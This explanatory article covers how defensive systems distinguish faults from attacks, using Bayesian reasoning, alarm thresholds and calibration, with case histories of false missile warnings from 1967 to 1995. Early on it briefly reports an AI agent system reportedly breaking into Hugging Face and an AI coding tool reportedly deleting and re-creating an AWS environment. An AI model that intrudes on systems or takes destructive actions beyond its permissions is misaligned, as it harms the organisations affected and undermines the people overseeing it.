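# How automated defensive systems can tell accidents and natural faults from deliberate attack

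## What it takes to tell an accident from an attack

Automated defensive systems watch for signs of trouble and either respond themselves or alert people that a response may be needed. They include missile-warning networks, air-defence computers, power-station alarms, security software and, more recently, AI agents. All of them deal with anomalies, which are observations that depart from a system's normal pattern, whatever the cause. Some anomalies come from faults, which are unintended departures from correct working, such as a worn part, a software error or a natural disturbance. Others come from attacks, which are acts meant to harm, deceive or gain unauthorised access to a system. Faults and attacks can look alike on a screen, but they call for different responses.

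Take a sensor at an unstaffed electricity substation that stops reporting. Engineers call this a silent failure, and it has many possible causes. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, sorted the causes of failure in computing systems into 31 likely kinds, several of which would fit. Radiation or a surge on the power line may have upset the electronics from outside. A component may have worn out. A technician may have entered a wrong setting by mistake, or skipped a procedure on purpose without seeing what would follow. Or somebody may have silenced the sensor in order to do harm. (Avižienis and colleagues use the word "fault" for malicious causes too, which is wider than the usage above.)

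An autonomous program acting in a way nobody intended is a fifth possibility. Avižienis and colleagues mentioned it only as a challenge that might come unexpectedly, and their example was the fictional computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, has since attributed an entire break-in at the company to an autonomous system of AI agents in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). People can also disagree about whether an incident was caused by such a program or by human error. After an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025, the Financial Times reported that an AI coding tool had decided to delete and re-create the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, namely misconfigured access controls, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Both accounts could be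 right, since loose access controls may have let the tool do it.

The silent substation is also a real case. On 29 December 2025, at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland lost contact with their grid operators but kept generating power. CERT Polska, one of the country's three national computer-security incident teams, found that intruders had deliberately wrecked the control units that carried the communication (*Energy Sector Incident Report*, 2026). Poland had low temperatures and snowstorms at the time, so the failure could easily have been blamed on the weather.

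### Four questions in one

Asking whether an event was an attack involves four questions: whether the signal is real, what caused it, whether the cause was hostile (attribution of intent), and who was behind it (attribution of authorship). Investigators can answer any one of these without answering the others.

Even a sensor's silence can be a false signal, because the sensor may be working perfectly while the radio link or the display has failed. Avižienis and colleagues note that the mechanisms that detect failures can themselves fail in two ways, by signaling a loss that never happened or by not signaling one that did.

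Cable damage that is first investigated as sabotage can turn out to be accidental. In January 2025 a communications cable between Sweden and Latvia broke in the Baltic Sea, and the Swedish authorities opened an investigation into gross sabotage and seized a ship. They released it about a week later. According to the Swedish Security Service's *Investigation into gross sabotage has been closed* (2025), the ship's black box and video footage showed that an anchor had dropped from its bracket, and the investigators attributed the damage to a combination of bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship, without hostile intent.

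In the other case, the Chinese-flagged carrier Yi Peng 3 cut two cables in November 2024 by dragging its anchor for a day and a half over 180 nautical miles. Although they knew the ship and the cause, Sweden's accident investigators could not say whether the crew had meant to do it (Jones, 2025, *Sweden says no proof Chinese ship meant to damage cables*). They found no conclusive evidence of a deliberate act, which would have put the ship and its crew at considerable risk. They also found that the lack of damage to the ship and the length of the drag made it less likely that the anchor had come loose by itself. They had waited more than a month for permission to examine the anchor and question the crew, and never got access to any electronic data. The investigators of the January break had such data, which probably explains why the two cases ended differently.

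Nobody doubts that the operation in Poland, which CERT Polska compared to arson, was hostile, but it is still unsettled who carried it out. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers largely matched those of a group known as Static Tundra. It judged the resemblance between the destructive software and the tools of another group, Sandworm, too weak to support a conclusion. The security companies ESET and Dragos nevertheless named Sandworm with moderate confidence, as The Hacker News (2026) noted. Both groups have links to the Russian state. The dispute makes very little difference to an engineer who has to restore a wind farm, but it matters more to a government considering a response.

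Hostility is harder to judge when an autonomous program breaks into a company's systems. The program does what an intruder does, and the company has to defend itself in the same way, even if no person wanted the break-in. The company may also learn only later whose program it was. Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI revealed in a post dated 21 July that its own models were involved, according to Fortune (2026).

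### Two errors, and why one threshold cannot cure both

A defender can make two kinds of error. A hostile-attribution error is mistaking an accident, a fault or an innocent act for an attack. (Psychologists call the habit of reading hostility into ambiguous acts hostile attribution bias.) A missed attack is mistaking an attack for a fault or innocent activity.

Mistaking an attack for a fault, or a fault for an attack, leads to the wrong remedy. Repair is the right response to a fault, but it will not help if an adversary has only made a healthy part look faulty, as Barbeau, Carle and colleagues (2019) point out in *Next Generation Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*. Mistaking a broken sensor for an intrusion may shut a plant down for hours, losing production. Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020), in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, asked 19 researchers, security experts and plant engineers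 whether they had any means of telling the two apart. Eighteen had adopted none, or knew of no method that came close to being robust. The sample is small and leans towards people who work on test installations, but the paper's own data show the same problem. A statistical detector could not distinguish a simulated leak attack from a leak-like fault on a water-distribution test bed.

Many detectors reduce the evidence to a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold, so the obvious adjustment is to move the threshold. Suppose that 100,000 anomalies include 100 attacks, and that the detector catches 99 of them but also flags 999 harmless anomalies. Operators tired of false alarms raise the threshold until only 100 harmless anomalies set it off. The detector might then catch only 70 of the attacks, because a careful intruder resembles ordinary traffic or an ordinary breakdown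 and so scores low. False alarms would fall by about nine-tenths, but missed attacks would rise from one to 30.

Because the scores of attacks and faults overlap, moving the detector's threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the defender needs evidence that separates the two groups better, such as readings from another kind of sensor, a record of who was logged in, or a phone call to the maintenance crew.

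### What one alarm is worth

How much should an alarm change anyone's mind? That depends partly on the base rate, the share of anomalies of a given kind that are attacks before anybody looks at the particular evidence. It also depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if there is an attack than if there is not. Bayes' rule combines them, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

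odds of attack after the evidence = odds of attack before × likelihood ratio

If one anomaly in 1,000 is an attack, the odds of an attack before any alarm are 1 to 999. The detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other anomalies, so an alarm is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99 times as likely for an attack as for anything else. Multiplying the initial odds by 99 gives 99 to 999, or a probability of about 9% that an alarm indicates an attack. Counting cases gives the same result, since the 100,000 anomalies above produced 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, and 99 out of 1,098 is about 9%.

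The many people who expect an answer near 99% are confusing the chance of an alarm given an attack with the chance of an attack given an alarm, and ignoring how rare attacks are. This is the base-rate fallacy, and in 2000 Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* showed what it means for computer security. Axelsson imagined a site with a few tens of workstations that logs 1,000,000 records a day. With two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, the base rate is 20 in a million. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that catches every intrusion can wrongly flag only about one harmless record in 100,000. If it catches just 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms falls only to 58%. But if it wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if it catches every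 intrusion. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions.

Axelsson admitted that these base rates were assumptions, and the test results that accompany the argument are now about 25 years old. Some detectors of the time came close to the required rate, while several raised false alarms ten to a thousand times too often. Regardless of these figures, the arithmetic holds wherever harmless events vastly outnumber attacks.

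False alarms also lead operators to miss real attacks. Axelsson cited studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Burglars have long known that a guard who has learned to ignore an alarm will also ignore it during a burglary.

The base rate of attacks can change, sometimes within a day. On the same 29 December, a smaller Polish heating plant, which serves about 50,000 residents, lost a steam turbine and its water-treatment system. Maintenance was under way, so the plant assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake and reported the event for information only. CERT Polska knew of similar events elsewhere and treated the stoppage as a possible attack. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reports that it was one. The plant's guess was reasonable,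 since stoppages during maintenance are usually caused by the maintenance, but the events elsewhere made an attack more likely than the plant knew. In the worked example, if a wave of attacks raises the base rate from one in 1,000 to one in ten, the same single alarm implies a 92% chance of attack instead of 9%.

### What a second alarm adds

If one alarm puts the probability of attack at only 9%, a defender can look for more evidence. Suppose a second detector of the same quality also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first one's. The odds of attack rise by another factor of 99 and become 9,801 to 999, a probability of about 91%.

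This result depends on the two detectors making their mistakes independently. If both read the same broken sensor, whatever fooled the first will also fool the second. Once the first alarm sounds, the second will sound whether or not there is an attack, so it adds almost no evidence. Its likelihood ratio is about 1, and the probability of an attack stays at 9%. Avižienis and colleagues describe a physical version of this problem, in which a single burst of electromagnetic radiation causes errors in several components at once.

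Even partial overlap between the detectors' false alarms makes the second alarm much weaker evidence. If one in ten of the first detector's false alarms has a cause that also trips the second, and the second has its usual 1% chance of a false alarm during the other nine, then the second alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 9. The two alarms together then give a roughly 47% probability of attack, down from 91% without the shared cause.

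Observations are independent evidence if no single fault or deception could produce them both. Deception matters here because an adversary can forge agreement between sensors. Two sensors of different makes on the same network wear out independently, but an attacker who controls the network can falsify both readings. Missile-warning operators try to get both kinds of independence through dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming a launch with two physically different kinds of sensor, such as infrared and radar.

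### How sure is sure enough

A probability does not settle what to do. The missing piece is what each mistake would cost. Call C_false the cost of acting when there is no attack, and C_miss the cost of failing to act when there is one. If the probability of attack is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and holding back has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

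p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general form of this rule for automated classifiers. Under the rule, a system can be right to act on the less likely explanation. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because the loss from fraud would far outweigh the customer's annoyance. Elkan's general form measures the loss from a mistake relative to the right choice in the same situation. This matters for defences because even a correct response usually causes some loss.

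The rule gives different thresholds for two steps an operator might take after an alarm. One is to save the logs and assign an analyst. Doing this needlessly is a loss of 1 unit, and failing to do it during an attack is a loss of 50, so the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The other is to shut the plant down. Doing this when there is no attack is a loss of 200, and failing to do it during an attack is a loss of 50, so the threshold is 200/250, or 80%. After a single alarm, the probability of attack is 9%, which is high enough to assign the analyst but too low to shut down. A second independent alarm raises it to 91%, which is high enough for both steps. If the same fault could have set off both alarms, only saving the logs and assigning the analyst is justified.

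Each escalation, meaning a step to a stronger or less reversible response, has its own threshold. The same probability of attack can be above some thresholds and below others, so it is often wrong to ask a detector for a single yes-or-no answer. Between thresholds, the system can abstain and request more evidence or a human decision.

Drastic responses require much stronger evidence. If acting wrongly does a thousand times as much harm as wrongly waiting, the threshold for acting is 99.9%. Starting from a base rate of one in 1,000, three fully independent alarms of the quality described above would fall just short of it. The formula doesn't determine how harmful each mistake is, so people who agree on every probability may still disagree about how bad a needless shutdown or missile launch would be, and therefore about when to act.

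### When a stated probability can be trusted

A cost threshold depends on calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. A system that routinely reports an 80% chance of attack, when only half of such cases are attacks, will trigger drastic steps when it should not.

Calibration is different from the ability to rank cases by giving the more dangerous ones higher scores. Suppose two systems assess the same 300 anomalies, which fall into three groups of 100.

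| Group | Attacks among 100 anomalies | System A's estimate | System B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5 | 5% | 1% |
| Suspicious | 30 | 30% | 60% |
| Alarming | 70 | 70% | 98% |

Both systems rank the groups correctly, so a test of ranking alone would score them equally, but only A is calibrated. Under the thresholds above, B would order a shutdown for all hundred alarming cases. Thirty of those are not attacks, and at 200 units each, the needless shutdowns would result in a loss of 6,000 units, compared with 3,500 for holding back in every case. B also underestimates the risk in the mild group. It puts the chance of attack at 1%, below the 2% threshold for calling the analyst, so it lets through five attacks. The resulting loss is 250 units, whereas investigating all hundred mild cases would have wasted 95.

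B's estimates are too low at the bottom of the scale and too high at the top. Elkan describes the same pattern in naive Bayesian classifiers, a simple and common type of learning program that treats each piece of evidence as independent. These programs tend to rank cases correctly, but their estimates crowd towards 0 and 1 because they make the shared-fault mistake of counting overlapping clues as separate ones, which multiplies the odds too many times. Elkan's remedy is to leave the scores unchanged and find by experiment which score corresponds to the intended threshold.

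Calibration without ranking is no use either. A third system that answered "35%" to all 300 anomalies would be perfectly calibrated, since 105 of them are attacks, but it would not help anyone decide which to investigate. A defence needs both properties, and developers can check for both using scoring rules that compare stated probabilities with outcomes, and corrections for a base rate that differs from the one in training. These methods require cases whose true cause someone eventually established. Security teams accumulate thousands of such cases. The record of a network that warns of nuclear missile attack contains only false alarms, so developers have no past attacks against which to test its "70%".

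## False warnings of missile attack, 1967 to 1995

Five false warnings of missile attack between 1967 and 1995 are documented well enough to compare. American officials wrote memos, since declassified, within days of the 1979 and 1980 warnings. The accounts of 1967 and 1983, and part of the account of 1995, depend much more on what officers remembered years or decades later.

### The Sun mistaken for a jammer, May 1967

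On 23 May 1967, heavy radio interference struck all three radars of the US Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, in Alaska, Greenland and northern England. These radars gave about 15 minutes' notice of missiles coming over the Arctic. Commanders regarded full-scale jamming of them as a potential act of war, and at first they took the interference for Soviet jamming. This was a reasonable guess, because three stations thousands of kilometres apart rarely fail in the same hour by chance. A simultaneous failure suggests a common cause, which could be an enemy.

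The Sun can also interfere with missile-warning radars. Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues (2016), in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*, describe a series of solar eruptions one day in May 1967, with a record radio burst at 606 megahertz. Nobody was measuring at 440 megahertz, the frequency the radars used, but the researchers think it virtually certain that the burst was extreme there too. The Sun was low in the sky at all three radar sites, and some of the antennas pointed straight at it. The crews also had little experience with the equipment, because NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command, had accepted a major upgrade only eight days earlier.

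Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American nuclear bombers, prepared additional aircraft for launch. Delores Knipp told EARTH Magazine in *Benchmarks* that some crews seem to have reached the runway, though no detailed accounts exist for each base.

A small Air Force solar forecasting unit inside NORAD's complex supplied the natural explanation. Arnold Snyder, the forecaster on duty, recalled almost fifty years later that the command post had asked whether anything was happening on the Sun. He recalled replying that half of it had blown away, then giving the details more calmly. According to the American Geophysical Union's *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* (2016), NORAD also learned that all three sites were in sunlight, and the "jamming" faded as the solar emissions faded. This timing is strong evidence of a natural cause, since the Soviets would have had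 no reason to match their jamming to solar activity.

Knipp and colleagues give no duration for the alert. Their evidence that the forecasters' information ended it comes from officers' recollections, including those of some co-authors, and from online tributes to the unit's late commander. "Brink of war" is therefore too strong for the evidence. They rightly point out that the storm was also disrupting radio links to aircraft, so bombers that took off might have been hard to call back. The storm could have both caused the alarm and made the response harder to reverse. SAC's procedure of "positive control", under which bombers turned round unless they received a coded order to continue, would have limited this danger.

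British radar operators had made the same mistake during the Second World War, when they took solar noise for enemy jamming. The 1967 scare finally persuaded the Air Force to expand its solar forecasting. In July 2002, another solar burst made a radar show several incoming objects that were not there, but forecasters had already seen the flare and issued a warning.

### A simulated attack on the live screens, November 1979

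By 1979 the United States also had satellites that detected the heat of a missile launch. On 9 November that year, the screens at NORAD headquarters in Colorado showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The system automatically passed the warning to Strategic Air Command and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

The attack was a test scenario that had entered the live warning display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the simulation was running as part of a software test and entered the live system in a way NORAD could never reproduce. Four months later, NORAD's commander was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both were at fault. NORAD had earlier requested a separate computer for such tests, but the request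 failed for lack of money.

Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Jimmy Carter in a memo that went through the White House under the heading *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Some of the sensors sent data directly to SAC and the Pentagon, bypassing NORAD's computer. Within a minute, officers there noticed that the satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and showed none of the 200 missiles. By Brown's account, officials took less than six minutes from the first alarm to conclude that there was no attack. In the meantime, ten fighters had taken off. The plane from which the president would command a nuclear war had also taken off without him.

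Later accounts describe a larger response. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes missile crews on heightened alert and bomber crews running to their planes. But Brown told Carter in a memo that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear forces had been ordered to raise their alert. Brown's memo is the better evidence because he wrote it within two weeks of the alarm and could question the people involved, although he also had an interest in reassuring the president.

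The six-minute figure is open to some doubt. According to a headline on a later National Security Archive collection, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's version. David Aaron, the deputy national security adviser, called Brown's explanation an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and said nobody could work out from it what had happened. Carter wrote on it that the event was a serious mistake and "should have been reported to me immediately", according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already complained to Carter that, according to reports, neither the president nor the defence secretary had heard about the alarm at the time. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, dismissed the complaint as propaganda (*Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*), but Brezhnev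 seems to have been right at least about the president.

### Random 2s, May and June 1980

NORAD's computer continuously sent the other command centres messages stating how many missiles were on their way. The number was normally zero, and the zeroes proved that the line was working. In the spring of 1980, a device that prepared these messages began replacing some of the zeroes with 2s. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and showed nothing unusual.

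On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and a backup command centre in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Nobody raised the alert, though NORAD began a technical investigation. The fault returned on 3 June and lasted much longer. On the blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear weapons, pieced together the sequence from declassified documents. The documents conflict in places, so some of the times below are approximate.

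| Washington time | False display | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | |
| 2:27 | | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28–2:29 | SAC's screen clears | NORAD reports no detections; crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
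| 2:39–2:40 | Pentagon: 220 land-based missiles, all listed as having already hit | Pentagon opens a routine conference call; NORAD judges the data false |
| 2:49 | | Pentagon upgrades the call to a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 2:51 | | The Pacific airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD formally states that there is no attack |
| 2:57–2:58 | | The conference ends, then SAC's alert |

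The president's command plane also taxied into position for take-off before the duty officer stopped it, according to a fact sheet that Carter's national security adviser, Brzezinski (1980), sent to Brown.

The screens contained good evidence of a fault. The missile counts jumped between round numbers and differed from one command centre to the next, when a real attack would have produced similar counts everywhere. The Pentagon's screen listed 220 missiles as having landed, but nobody had noticed an explosion. Above all, the satellites and radars showed no missiles. Brown wrote in a memo to Carter on 7 June (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980) that the duty officers had known from the beginning that the alarm was probably false. They still took 33 minutes to stand down completely.

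The alarm of 6 June came while NORAD had its computers configured as they had been three days earlier, to try to reproduce the error. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles. A software change meant to catch the fault did not catch it in time, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays, and the Pentagon's conference call ended about four minutes after the first false count. SAC ended its own alert 17 minutes after that count.

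Investigators eventually concluded that a 46-cent computer chip was the most likely cause, but they never proved it. Podvig points out that a chip that inserted 2s does not explain the 9,000 missiles reported on 28 May or the six that the Pentagon saw on 6 June. According to the National Security Archive, Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

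### Brzezinski's night-time call

A more frightening and much-repeated story about these alarms comes from the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became defence secretary. Gates had heard it from Brzezinski. In this account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning with a call reporting that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. One minute before he meant to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

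The date of the call is uncertain. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) places it in November 1979, as the National Security Archive did in 2012. Kimball (2019), in a nearly identical text, places it on 3 June 1980. The hour of the call and the jump from about 200 missiles to more than 2,000 both fit the June date, but Gates blamed an exercise tape, which caused the November alarm.

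Odom's own notes give further reason to doubt the story. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski about a call Odom had received from the Pentagon at four in the morning on 3 October 1979. One West Coast radar had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would come down off Oregon. Odom added that the duty officer should technically have started a different kind of call that included Brzezinski and Brown. Odom found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). After the alarm of 3 June 1980, Odom wrote: "I monitored the call last night – eerie" (National Security Archive). If that note was for Brzezinski, as most of Odom's were, its wording suggests that Brzezinski had slept through the alarm. Odom's cover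 note on the November alarm doesn't mention a call to Brzezinski either.

Officials also told reporters in November 1979 that the alert had not been urgent enough to justify notifying top officials (NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979)), though they may have been playing down its seriousness. None of this rules out a call, and Brzezinski or Gates may have combined memories of two or three real nights. But a second-hand memory with an uncertain date is weak evidence that the United States came within a minute of a recommendation to retaliate.

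### Five launches, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the system's command post south of Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. By his account, he took about five minutes to do so. Ground radars could have detected real missiles only some minutes after that, and they never detected any. Investigators attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellite's sensors had registered as the flames of rocket engines. No Soviet preparations to retaliate appear in the usual account.

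Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. The system was new and he did not fully trust it, no other source confirmed the launches, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. In some interviews he admitted that he had never been certain.

This story comes from what Petrov and other former Soviet officers said in the 1990s and afterwards, not from documents of the time like Brown's memos. Podvig repeats the reasoning about five missiles but warns that the real story is "a bit more complicated". Petrov's job was to assess and report a warning. People above him would have decided whether to retaliate, and they would also have had radars to check, so a different report from Petrov would not by itself have started a war.

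Soviet documents confirm how tense that autumn was. KGB summaries from Ukraine, in a National Security Archive collection (2018), recorded a fear of war among ordinary people and the elite. In November the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, publicly acknowledged that the Soviet Union could not tell a NATO exercise from a real attack. An officer who shared that fear would have thought an attack more likely before the alarm sounded, and would have needed stronger evidence to dismiss the alarm.

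### A real rocket, January 1995

Sometimes a warning system correctly detects a missile, but the missile's purpose is unclear. In March 1980, American officers detected Soviet launches from the Kuril Islands. The launches were not unusual, but one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so the Pentagon called a threat conference (Odom, 1980, in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*).

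The best-known case of this kind occurred on 25 January 1995, when scientists launched a four-stage rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was larger and flew higher than earlier rockets from the site. Russian early-warning radar detected it correctly, but its path looked to the operators like that of a missile fired from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

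The alarm went up the chain of command and activated the briefcase through which President Boris Yeltsin could authorise a nuclear launch. Continued tracking showed within minutes that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Yeltsin announced the next day that the briefcase had been in use for the first time.

That announcement is evidence from the time, but it came from a politician in the middle of an unpopular war in Chechnya, and some commentators suspected it was a show of strength. Most accounts of the minutes before it, including how seriously anyone considered retaliation, come from later interviews. Specialists still disagree about how dangerous the incident was.

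The radar had made no mistake, so better sensors would not have prevented this alarm. The operators did not have the written notice announcing a launch from that place. With it, they could have judged a research flight far more probable than an attack.

### Did human judgement save the day?

Sensible people overruled the machines' false alarms in 1967, 1979 and 1980, which is the usual lesson of these episodes, but they could draw on evidence that the misleading equipment had not produced. In 1967, someone at NORAD thought to ask about the Sun. In 1979 and 1980, officers compared the screens with what the sensors showed. Good judgement would have been much less useful to an officer at SAC who had only the number 2,020 to go on.

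Having that evidence did not always lead to quick decisions. On 3 June 1980, the Pentagon moved to a more serious level of conference nine minutes after NORAD had called the data false. Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater wrote in a Senate report that the duty officer did this to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation far too generous and argues that neither conference should have taken place that morning. The officers' checklists had no entry for a display that made no sense. In Podvig's view, having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything", because people who expect an attack at any minute base their procedures on that expectation and then interpret ambiguous data according to it.

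Petrov's reasoning was weak in a different way, because it depended on an assumption about how the enemy would attack. In the terms of Bayes' rule, it was a claim about a likelihood ratio, which here is how much more probable the report would be in a malfunction than in an attack. To use invented numbers, suppose an officer believes that only one attack in 1,000 would begin with about five missiles, while half of all malfunctions would produce a count that low. The report is then 500 times more probable in a malfunction. Even if the officer had thought an attack and a malfunction equally likely beforehand, the probability of attack falls to 0.2%. If the enemy would instead open one attack in five with a handful of missiles, perhaps to destroy the leadership or blind the radars, the same report leaves a 29% chance of attack. An enemy who knew that Soviet officers dismissed small attacks would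 have had a good reason to plan one.

Petrov's rule of judging an alarm by the size of the attack fails on the other alarms. The November 1979 simulation was designed to imitate an attack of the size planners expected, so an officer using the rule would have believed it. In 1995 the Russians worried about a single missile, since one nuclear explosion at high altitude could have disabled their radars before a larger strike. That worry seems sensible, which would mean Petrov was partly lucky in 1983. The absence of radar confirmation was better evidence than the count of five missiles, but Petrov had to report before radar could have detected any.

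### Brown's assurance

In a memo to the president on 7 June 1980, Harold Brown called the situation "very serious" and admitted that the alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computer system. Six days later, in *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) suggested that officials tell the public that the automated parts of the system might occasionally produce misleading indications, but that human safeguards would catch all of them. Officials would also say there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer information.

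Brown had some grounds for this. SAC's bombers had started their engines but had not moved, and Brown pointed out that this fell far short of the 1950s and 1960s, when armed bombers were always in the air. The direct links to the sensors had also worked each time. But "no chance" went far beyond what the record could show. By then the safeguards had worked in four computer alarms in seven months. Even if each alarm had been a fair and independent test, safeguards that failed in 53% of alarms would still succeed four times in a row about 5% of the time. By the same 5% standard, even thirty successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%, so confidence in the safeguards had to come mainly from their design.

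According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Brown's assurance covered only American decisions. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and respond with their own, an unnamed defence official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good.

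Some of the doubts came from inside the White House. In the autumn of 1979 Odom had objected to a new option in the nuclear war plan for launching missiles while an attack was still on its way, because warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack (National Security Archive, 2019). The option mattered for Brown's promise because it left less time for human safeguards to work before an irreversible launch. After the June alarms, Odom called in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* for an outside commission instead of an in-house review by Brown. Odom also wanted forces that could survive a first strike, so that a president could choose when to respond rather than having to do so within the five or ten minutes that NORAD could offer.

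Brown also worried about the opposite error. The memo of 7 June expressed a determination that repeated false alarms should not cause officers to ignore a real one. According to the Hart and Goldwater report, physical events such as missile tests led to between 1,500 and 2,000 routine warning conferences a year in 1979 and 1980, fewer than 100 of which involved a possible threat to North America. NORAD also told the senators that there were two or three computer or communication errors a year. Nobody had recorded these errors before June 1980, so nobody could calculate how often they occurred or check whether each one really was an error.

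That check mattered because a false display could itself be the result of an attack. Hart and Goldwater worried that an adversary might feed erroneous data into the system to confuse its operators. The day after the first June alarm, officials did not know enough about the cause to rule this out. In *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski told Carter that they did not yet know what had triggered the display. The officers had correctly concluded that no missiles were coming, but they could not tell from this whether the cause was a broken part or sabotage.

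By July the military had changed the procedure that had sent the bomber crews to their planes. According to *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper in the National Security Archive, SAC would no longer raise its alert on a displayed missile count alone. It would wait until NORAD expressed confidence in the system or data came directly from the sensors.

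## How missile-warning rules trade speed against false alarms

When SAC stopped raising its alert on displayed missile counts alone, it gave up some speed to avoid false alarms. Its successor, US Strategic Command, addressed the same trade-off in far more detail in a 111-page instruction, SI 534-16, in 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a security research group, obtained a censored copy in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act. The institute's director, Hayes (2026), goes through the rules in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* and warns that a later instruction may have replaced them. Much of the equipment may also have changed. The standard for strategic warning seems to have stayed the same, since a U.S. Space Force (2022) directive still calls for reliable and unambiguous information from warning units.

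### From a flash of heat to a warning

The instruction divides warning into three steps. Detection means distinguishing a missile launch or nuclear explosion from solar glare, aurora, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means using details such as location and direction to work out whether the event threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. Notification means sending command centres the "who, what, when, and where" they need for a decision.

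Operators can adjust the balance between doing each step well and producing anomalous reports, such as a launch report triggered by glare. But according to the instruction, "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". A filter strict enough to remove all glare would also remove the signals of some faint missiles.

A notification does not include the reason for a launch. A "missile threat" is any missile event that could threaten North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, or American forces and allies. This definition depends on what a missile could hit, so it covers both a stray test missile and a deliberate attack. The instruction treats planned American and Canadian launches separately, along with scheduled foreign launches from foreign test ranges. It also has a category for research rockets like the one that alarmed Russia in 1995, but only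 for domestic or cooperative launches. Operators know the purpose of all these launches because someone told them beforehand.

### One satellite, two standards

Strategic warning, which supports decisions about nuclear war, must be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous". It relies on two kinds of sensor, an approach called dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect a missile soon after launch, and radars detect it later.

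Theatre warning covers shorter-range missiles fired at troops and allies within a region. These missiles arrive so quickly that commanders have adopted "assured" warning, which puts speed ahead of certainty and accepts more false reports. The name is confusing because "assured" refers to the promptness of the warning, not its accuracy.

The two policies follow from the same comparison, between the harm of acting on a false alarm and the harm of acting too late in a real attack. Suppose that staying outside during a real attack is 99 times as harmful to a garrison as running to the shelter needlessly. Sheltering is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real missile exceeds 1%. Launching nuclear missiles at a country that has not attacked would be vastly worse than answering a real attack late, so the threshold for that decision is close to 100%. A strategic warning does not launch anything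 by itself, but it leaves a president only minutes to reconsider, so it makes sense to apply some of that caution before issuing the warning.

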